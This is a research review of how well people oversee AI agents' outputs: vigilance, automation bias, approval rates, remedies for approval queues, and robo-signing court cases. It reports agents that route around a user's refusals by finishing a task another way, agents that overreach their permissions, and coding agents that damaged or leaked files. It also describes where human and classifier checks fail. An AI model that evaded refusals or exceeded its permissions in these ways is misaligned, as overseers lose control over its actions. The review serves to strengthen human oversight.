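Only the last method was significantly worse than writing by hand. The clearest result is that 49% of the 83 replies the AI wrote without any user input missed a key point. Users chose when to work that way, so those who did may have cared less about the task. Still, they sent replies that contradicted or ignored instructions they had received minutes before.

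Zindulka and colleagues read all the bad replies and judged that most of those that missed the briefing would have been believable. AI help roughly halved the rate of spelling and grammar errors. Reviewers who take polish as a sign of care will therefore trust AI-assisted drafts more, even though these drafts are more likely to leave something out.

The participants were paid per task and faced no consequences for a poor reply, which the researchers think may have made them too willing to accept what the AI offered. The AI was a small model from 2024. A better model would write better replies, but it would still lack any fact that appears only in a briefing it was not given. People also make mistakes when no AI is involved, as the 13% for handwritten replies shows.

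### Long watches

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

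Many laboratory studies have since found a similar decline, but it doesn't always appear in real work. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts in England who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts became faster and raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to detect cancer did not change significantly. They were trained for the work, knew it mattered, and read X-rays that varied much more than Mackworth's dial.

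These findings suggest that fatigue alone doesn't explain the testers' results. Mackworth's watchers still caught more than 70% of the signals after two hours, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands near the start. Most of the testers probably weren't reading the prompts closely to begin with. Shortening shifts would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem.

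### Rare targets

An alert reviewer can still miss rare items, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

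Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. They argued that people had often seen the rare target but had already pressed "no" out of habit. Later experiments partly supported both sides. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that when the pictures were harder, people still often missed rare targets even though they could correct their answers.

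The dispute matters for approval queues because a short sending delay like Gmail's would help a reviewer who notices the wrong price just after clicking "approve", but not one who never notices it.

The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that setting, where cancer is rare. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

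Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with email in *Hacking the Human*. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1%. The messages were incoming, and an attack differs from an agent's honest mistake, but of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to a person working through a long run of mostly harmless email.

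This gives the example company another reason not to have people read everything. Only 0.5% of its drafts are bad, compared with about 8% of the drafts that its automated check holds. On Wolfe's figures, moving from one target in a hundred to one in ten cuts the share of targets that reviewers miss roughly in half, even if they read each item with the same care. The same effect means that if the agent improves and makes a tenth as many mistakes, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain.

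### Whether expertise protects people

Automation bias can make people miss events they would have caught without an automated aid. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time because they were watching the gauges.

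Students in a simulator have little reason to care, which may explain part of the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of people who received advice from AI. They counted nine that found automation bias, though they listed one twice, and four that found none. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of the studies that found the bias recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did show the bias on familiar work, it was much weaker.

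The pattern is encouraging for a company whose refunds supervisor reviews refund emails, but it rests on a few studies that also differ in other ways. One large exception is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but the effect remained large even though reading mammograms was the radiologists' job.

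Experts may also be better at correcting what an AI has written than at noticing what it has left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) tested software that labeled medical terms in clinical notes before an expert saw them. The experts could accept, change or reject each label and add any that the software had missed. They corrected many of the software's errors but took less initiative in adding labels of their own. The Stanford clinicians who used AI-drafted replies may have had the same weakness.

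### Remedies, and how well researchers have tested them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect more than 20 ways to support people who oversee agents. They argue that current agent products wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that companies should combine several remedies. Their position paper reports no trial of any remedy on people overseeing agents. The table lists the remedies alongside the most relevant tests from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues propose every remedy listed except the fixed maximum load, which comes from Reid and colleagues.

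| Remedy | What an email reviewer would do | Who took part in the closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Decide what the customer is owed before seeing the draft | Veterinary radiologists |
| Forced questions | Name an assumption behind the draft before approving it | People reviewing AI plans and drafts |
| Planted errors | Look for known bad drafts mixed in with real ones | Airport screeners and radiologists |
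| Second reviewer | Read a draft that a colleague has also read | Pairs in a flight simulator |
| Maximum load | Stop after a set number of drafts | Airport screeners |
| Breaks and rotation | Alternate between the queue and other work | Mackworth's watchers |

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer beforehand. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs in an online experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than simply showing the suggestion and an explanation did. People least liked the designs that worked best. Ziadeh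 and Knoche also conclude from earlier studies that people use AI more appropriately when they form a view first, but they give no effect sizes.

An experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were no slower than the others, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

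Greater independence is still useful for outbound email, because most of the harm comes from approving bad drafts. The refunds supervisor could see the order record first and enter the amount the customer should get. The software would then show the draft and highlight any difference. This would catch the $900 promise even if the supervisor wouldn't have been suspicious of it. But the method only suits messages with a short, definite answer, and not, for example, a reply to a journalist, because nobody can write down in advance what a good one should say.

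#### Forced questions about a draft

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced checks on AI-written documents. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI had prepared a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers put an error into each of three plans, for example by leaving out an essential step, and the error carried over into the draft.

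Before giving a final verdict, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore shows that one question worked better than the other, but not that either worked better than no question.

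The accuracy results are also inconsistent. In the main text, the people who looked for assumptions were the most accurate. In the appendix, after a statistical model adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for those who just clicked "Proceed". The appendix also reverses the main text on which tasks people found harder, so the appendix analysis may have counted wrong answers as right ones. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve this, the result is weak support for adding questions to an approval screen.

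Participants rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of faulty drafts they accepted. A company testing a new approval screen should therefore count the errors reviewers catch, and not rely on asking them whether the screen helped.

#### Planted errors

Airports routinely use planted errors. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This measures how well screeners are doing and gives them something to find.

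Finding more targets seems to help. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new US airport screeners. They detected threats better when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better on a block of bags with few threats right after a block in which half the bags contained threats and they got feedback on every answer. The experiment did not establish how long the benefit lasts.

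A company can't get the same effect by planting a few errors through the day. In the example company's queue, four planted errors would raise the share of bad drafts from 8% to only 12%. Raising the share to half would take 90 planted errors, which would nearly double the reading. A practice session each morning with 20 drafts, ten of them bad, would be closer to what the screeners did and would take about an hour at three minutes a draft.

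Reviewers probably need feedback on the planted errors they miss. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants began with three wrong suggestions, and this did not make them better at catching later errors. A reviewer who approves a planted error and never hears about it either learns nothing or learns that approving is safe.

The measured catch rate also depends on which errors the company plants. Beck and colleagues' participants would have scored 82% if tested only on a wrong digit, and 31% if tested only on a misapplied rule. If a company plants only obvious errors, its reviewers will look better than they are, so the planted drafts should resemble mistakes its agent has really made. They should also come from several reviewers' areas of work, because a press officer missing an error about refunds doesn't show that the press office is careless.

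Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a signal that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge employees. Reviewers who expect to be punished for misses have a reason to reject everything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but delay good messages. The company should therefore also count wrongly rejected drafts.

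#### A second reviewer

If two people each catch half the bad drafts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 75%, but if they miss exactly the same drafts, the second person adds nothing. Anthropic's experiment suggests some overlap in mistakes even between people and software. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The same features may have made a command hard for both the classifier and people to judge.

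Two people may also rely on each other. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone in a flight simulator. The pairs were just as likely to miss an event that the computer aid had not announced, and just as likely to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. This is a poor sign for rules that rely on reviewers being aware of the bias, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

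The pairs in the simulator worked side by side. A company would do better to have its two reviewers judge a draft separately, with neither seeing the other's decision, as EU law normally requires for remote biometric identification. It could also give them different information. One might compare the draft with the order record while the other reads it as the customer would, so that they are less likely to miss the same mistake. Separate review doubles the cost, so it is probably worthwhile only for a small group of messages, such as filings and large refunds.

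#### Workload limits, breaks and rotation

No experiment described here tested a limit on approvals per person. The nearest evidence is from *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016), which used four months of planted threat images to measure how well airport screeners detected threats at different times. Screeners detected fewer threats in longer shifts when many bags were coming through, and the decline began within the first ten minutes of those busy shifts. Managers did not assign the busy shifts at random, so other differences between quiet and busy periods may have contributed.

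The finding suggests that limiting drafts per hour matters more than limiting hours alone. A reviewer with 108 drafts spread over a day has a little over four minutes for each. If 60 of them arrive on Monday morning and the company wants them answered by ten o'clock, the same reviewer may have one minute for each, which the daily total would not show.

In Mackworth's experiments, alternating half an hour at the dial with half an hour of rest kept watchers' performance close to its starting level. The mammography results suggest that skilled people doing varied work may not need such frequent breaks. Reviewing email is more varied than watching a dial, but an agent's routine replies can be very similar, so a company should measure its own reviewers' performance before choosing a schedule.

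Rotation can also mean moving people between reviewing the agent's drafts and writing replies without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly to preserve skill, since a person who no longer writes refund emails may forget the exceptions to the 30-day rule. They cite no trial that measured the benefit for people who oversee agents. In the example company, two employees could take turns, one reviewing drafts while the other answers customers by hand. Each would read about 54 drafts a day, and the company could use the planted errors to check whether the two together catch more mistakes than one person reading all 108 drafts.

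## Usage logs, interviews and surveys of people who approve agents' work

In an experiment, researchers know which items are bad and can count the ones people miss. Companies rarely know which of the items their staff review are bad, but they have logs of what people clicked and can ask them how they decide. In the logs, programmers approve nearly everything their agents ask to do, while doctors and nurses ignore most AI-drafted replies to their patients.

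### Programmers who approve almost everything

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figure as 93%, and neither account explains the difference. When Claude Code instead describes a plan and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Many of these rules allow anything written in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. At some time, 62% of users had switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched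 off. The 97% excludes everything the agents did without a request.

A rate that high suggests rubber-stamping, and Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, although it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and two users each approve 97%. The careful user refuses all five dangerous requests, plus another 25 because they would rather do the job another way. The careless user refuses 30 at random, which catches an average of 0.15 dangerous requests.

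An approval rate is more informative where bad items are common. About nine of the 108 drafts in the example company's queue are bad. A reviewer who approved 97% of the queue would reject about three drafts, so at least six bad messages would go out even if every rejection was correct. A company can make the same estimate for its own queue by having someone slowly reread a sample and count the bad drafts.

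The 39% figure for plans shows that users do push back on some things. A plan is in ordinary language, doesn't come up dozens of times an hour, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step. Email drafts are as easy to read as plans, but in a long queue they can become as monotonous as permission requests. It is hard to say whether email reviewers would come closer to the figure for plans or the one for permission requests.

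The experiment in which 1,053 testers refused only 14% of clearly dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands the testers should have refused.

### Serious harm with manual and automated approval

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

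Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a classifier decides, 2.4% did. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind the safety system flagged. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind and the system flagged 100 manual and 300 automated ones, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm, and the advantage of auto mode would disappear. The advantage would be real if the system flagged both kinds equally often.

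The users in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode did not become the default until August, so anyone using it by May had chosen to turn it on. These users may have been more experienced or worked on different projects.

Standing permissions also complicate the comparison. Auto mode sets aside the broadest ones, so its classifier examines commands that could run in a manual session without a request for approval. Some of the harm in the manual group may therefore have come from actions that nobody reviewed. That harm would still count against manual approval as programmers use it in practice, but a company that allows its email agent no standing permissions may not see the same gap between its reviewers and a classifier.

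*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. People often chose "ask me" when they wrote the rules, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

### Clinicians who ignore most drafts

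Hospitals have some of the best logs of outbound messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed how 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, and the professional could start from the draft or write from scratch. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the study covered more than 55,000 messages, and staff clicked "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time when shown a draft. Clicking opened the draft for editing, so even fewer patients received the AI's reply as written.

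The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of all messages. The 19.4% probably refers only to messages that were answered. If so, of every 1,000 drafts, 800 were for messages that got no reply, about 161 were for messages that someone answered from scratch, and about 39 were used as a starting point. Most of the unused drafts are therefore not evidence that a reviewer found a fault. They did give reviewers more to read, and the researchers suggest drafting replies only to messages that are likely to benefit.

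Use of the model's drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch, but the time staff spent reading and editing drafts often offset this saving.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as using a draft. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but in 302 of those, less than a tenth of the wording matched what they sent. The researchers think some clinicians had opened the draft by accident. The model had the same instructions in every department, yet neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%.

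*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found similarly low use in other live systems. Use was 12% in one, 20% in another, and between 17.5% and 35.8% in a third, reported by Afshar and colleagues. In the third, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

| What counted as using the draft | Study | Share |
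|---|---|---|
| Starting from it | Dutch hospital | 58% of replies |
| Keeping at least a tenth of the wording | Dutch hospital | 25% of replies |
| Starting from it | New York | 19.4% of drafts shown |
| Using it with little or no editing | Afshar and colleagues | 2.6% of drafts |

The last row is closest to what a programmer does when clicking "approve". *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that clinicians in live trials nearly always edited drafts before sending them.

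### How much of a draft a clinician would change

A larger 2026 study from Dartmouth compared AI drafts with replies clinicians had written, but it did not log approvals. Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes it as a study of an online portal that uses AI to draft replies. But the hospital does not allow these models on live messages, according to the paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with the clinicians' own replies, trained models on 144,000 of the pairs, and drew their tests from the rest.

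To estimate how much editing a draft would save, the researchers split a clinician's reply into sentences and used a model to find matching content in the draft. They counted anything missing from the draft as text the clinician would have to add, and anything left over as text to delete. On 100 partly synthetic messages, drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The researchers combined the two figures using a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower one, and estimated that such drafts would reduce editing by about 26%.

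That leaves clinicians with roughly three quarters of the work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said in Dartmouth's release that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message may be better off writing it from scratch. He guessed that the share needing edits would have to fall below 30% for drafts to help substantially.

Some of the mismatch was in substance. Small models with minimal instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians did in 34% of replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only corrected the AI's sentences might never have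 asked about pregnancy.

Much of the mismatch, however, came from differences between individual clinicians. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best AI drafts did. Clinicians would apparently rewrite a competent colleague's reply too, so discarding a draft is weak evidence that it was bad, just as approval is weak evidence that a command was safe.

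### Why clinicians rewrite and programmers approve

Doctors edit some AI text very lightly, even though they answer personally for the advice they give patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used software that listens to a visit and drafts the medical note. In the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unedited.

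The same physicians are responsible for those notes, and the drafts did contain errors. Of 356 notes examined closely, 11.5% contained invented information and 18% had an omission. But two thirds had no error, so leaving 15% unedited doesn't prove that anybody was careless. Individual physicians changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average, which suggests that the amount of editing depends heavily on habit.

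How easy a draft is to rewrite probably explains more. In the Dutch hospital, replies written from scratch had a median of 34 words, which a clinician can type in a minute or two. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that clinicians who made real use of a draft took 19 seconds longer to begin a reply but saved 14 seconds of writing. The difference in total time was not significant. Rewriting a visit note takes much longer, and a programmer who refuses a command may have to work out another way to do the task.

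Draft quality also matters. The software has access to the conversation that a visit note summarizes, but it often lacks information needed to reply to a patient. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and one of the main kinds of edit they made to the AI's answers was adapting generic text to local practice. The AI's answers were generally accurate, so much of this editing made correct answers useful rather than fixing errors.

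The largest difference between programmers and clinicians may be what happens when they do nothing. Claude Code stops until the user answers, and answering "yes" lets it continue. A clinician can ignore a draft and start a blank reply with one click, and the Dutch hospital's software did not let clinicians send a draft directly. Unlike the programmer, the clinician also never asked for the work under review.

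An approval queue for email usually puts the reviewer in the programmer's position, with a finished message and a button to send it. A company could bring the reviewer closer to the clinician's position by adding an equally prominent button beside "approve" for writing the reply from scratch. Reviewers would probably rewrite more replies, but they might not catch more errors.

Some of the eye doctors edited the text directly, while others told the AI what to change. Sharma and colleagues found that giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors, which is another reason for reviewers to read the new version before it goes out.

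### What programmers say about permission requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and social media, and based the survey's answer options on the interviews. Respondents could choose more than one way of handling requests:

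- 48% read requests carefully.
- 34% skim them.
- 32% check which file the request names.
- 21% approve by default.

In a separate question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with 48% who said they read the requests carefully. People may sincerely count a glance at the file name as close attention. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

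The interviews help explain why. One participant said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and only test whether the result ran. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A supervisor who quickly approves 50 emails promising refunds might only be busy, and might not want the system to send such emails without asking.

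One participant had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The participant could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Similarly, if a reviewer rejects an email that discloses a customer's debts, the agent might put the same details in a chat message. A rejection should therefore apply to sending that information to that recipient through any channel the agent can use.

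Respondents were much stricter about some kinds of access, and 59% said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information. The question was about coding assistants on people's own machines, so the result doesn't show how many would refuse to work with a company's email agent, or whether respondents would still refuse access under a deadline.

### Reviewers who were confident and wrong

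Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) compared what people believed about their checking with what they caught. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom realized only afterwards that they had accepted work without evaluating it. Then 36 people who knew Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the built-in tests did not reveal. In one, it added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

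Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did something beyond running the compulsory tests. In 23 of those, this was only a generic step, such as rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the fault but did not recognize what it meant. In a log of these sessions, the reviewers would appear active and diligent.

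Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether participants had fixed the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that gap is the time the repair itself takes, so a company can't assume that slower reviewers are better, but very short review times are still a useful warning.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be partly chance. If it is real, a planted error might make a reviewer more attentive for only the next draft or two.

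The confidence ratings are a reason to distrust surveys in which companies say their staff review what AI writes. Staff can honestly say they checked a message and be wrong about whether the check could have found anything. Managers who fill in these surveys are also usually describing what other people do. A survey can reasonably establish whether a company has an approval step or how much time people think it takes, but not how many bad messages the step stops.

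### What went wrong in 290 reports

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. The researchers sorted 100 reports by hand to define the categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

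User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, one request was to run a file called setup.py. It looked routine, but approving it authorized whatever code the file contained.

Incident reports like these can't show how often review fails. They probably also understate careless approval, because people who clicked "yes" without reading have more reason to keep quiet or blame the software than people who lost files because the agent ignored an instruction.

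Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for fewer, more informative approvals. Their system holds an agent's file changes in a separate area, where the user can see their combined effect before accepting them. It asks in advance only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from users than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded just as often.

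A company could apply the idea to email by holding a batch of messages in an outbox and showing the reviewer a summary, such as 40 replies, three of which promise refunds totaling $2,700. A reviewer who would approve each promise separately might well notice that total. Unlike a file, though, an email can't be recovered once the reviewer accepts the batch, so the reviewer would still need to read the three refund promises one by one.

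## Past cases of people signing what they had not read

Usage logs show how often people approve something, but seldom whether they read it first. Court cases sometimes reveal this, because a judge can order a company to hand over its computer records and lawyers can question its employees under oath. Several cases since the 1990s concern organizations that produced documents by the thousand and had a person sign or approve them. The signers had much the same job as someone who approves AI agents' messages, although no language model wrote the documents.

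### Affidavits in foreclosure cases

In many US states, a lender must go to court before it can take a borrower's home. The mortgage servicer, which collects the loan payments, usually supports the case with an affidavit, a sworn statement about the loan. In the foreclosure crisis that began in 2007, servicers' employees swore that they controlled the loan files and had personal knowledge of their contents. Many had never looked at the files, and signing affidavits this way became known as "robo-signing".

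Jeffrey Stephan led the document team at Ally Financial, formerly GMAC, and had to review 10,000 foreclosure cases a month. He admitted under oath that he never read the paperwork, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, and Ally halted evictions in 23 states. In a month of 21 eight-hour days, Stephan had about one minute per case even if he did nothing else. A manager at another servicer testified that its management team together signed about 18,000 documents a month.

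More time would not have helped some of the signers. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer who was defending 3,000 homeowners, collected 150 depositions from bank employees. Many of the employees barely knew what a mortgage was, and some could not define "affidavit", according to the Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts*. Several said they had known they were lying. Ticktin had a reason to look for the worst witnesses, so the depositions don't show how common such ignorance was.

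GMAC apologized for what it called a procedural error. In a statement published in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, it said its internal review had so far found no false statements about details such as loan balances. That may be true, since unread documents can still be mostly right. But a court accepts an affidavit because somebody claims to have checked the facts, and nobody had checked the facts in these affidavits.

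In 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, according to the Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*. Of that sum, $1.5 billion was for about 750,000 borrowers (Kim, 2012, *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal*), an average of $2,000 each. An independent monitor would check that the servicers complied. The settlement also covered improper fees and other abuses, so the $25 billion does not measure what robo-signing alone cost the banks.

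### A lawyer's name on a debt letter

In 1991 Christ Clomon received five letters about a $9.42 debt for magazines. They carried the letterhead and signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for a debt-collection agency. A computer had produced them, as it did for about a million debtors a year, and the signature was a mechanical copy. Jackson had approved the standard wording and the procedure for sending the letters, but he never saw Clomon's file or the letters to her.

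In *Clomon v. Jackson*, a federal appeals court ruled that Jackson, a lawyer, had broken the US law against false or misleading statements in debt collection. Judge Cabranes (1993) explained that a lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies that the lawyer supervised the sending of the letter and formed an opinion about that debtor's case, at least if the letter doesn't say otherwise. Jackson had done neither. Later courts called this requirement "meaningful involvement".

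Jackson's approval resembles the standing approvals that AWS accepts for routine operations, in which a person approves a type of message once. His letters, however, implied that he had considered each debtor's case individually. One said that, after a review of the debtor's file, Jackson was "suggesting" further measures. A standing approval for "Your bicycle will arrive on Tuesday" doesn't create this problem. But if an agent writes "I have looked into your complaint" above the name of a supervisor who has never seen the complaint, that sentence is false even if the rest of the email is correct.

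A quick look at each letter may not solve the problem. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), another appeals court considered a lawyer who had looked at the data for nearly every account, for perhaps a few seconds each. The court called this a "veneer" of compliance because the lawyer had only checked for obvious errors and had not judged whether the debts were valid.

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

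The law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock in 2011 over a credit-card debt of about $8,000, on behalf of Midland Funding, which had bought the debt. Bock then sued the firm, and Judge McNulty's opinion in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014) describes how the firm worked.

Software and non-lawyers checked the data for problems such as a bankruptcy, a bad address or an expired deadline. They then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and placed it in a queue for one lawyer, Ralph Gulko. One of his screens showed the complaint, and the other showed a summary of the data with any warnings. He signed by typing "GD", for "good".

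Gulko reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days. On the day he approved the complaint against Bock, he reviewed 673 and rejected 10. Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds.

McNulty had no objection to the automation. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has done two things:

- drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it
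- made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it

Gulko had done neither. His speed was only part of the problem. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland. The complaint began with the claim that Midland owned the account, and Gulko could not have checked that from his two screens, however long he studied them.

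The firm replied that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty considered this irrelevant because the complaint misled by implying that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. A message can therefore break this law even if everything it states is accurate.

Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the statute allowed without proof of a loss. The firm appealed, and two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the FTC, supported Bock. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) quotes their argument that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard".

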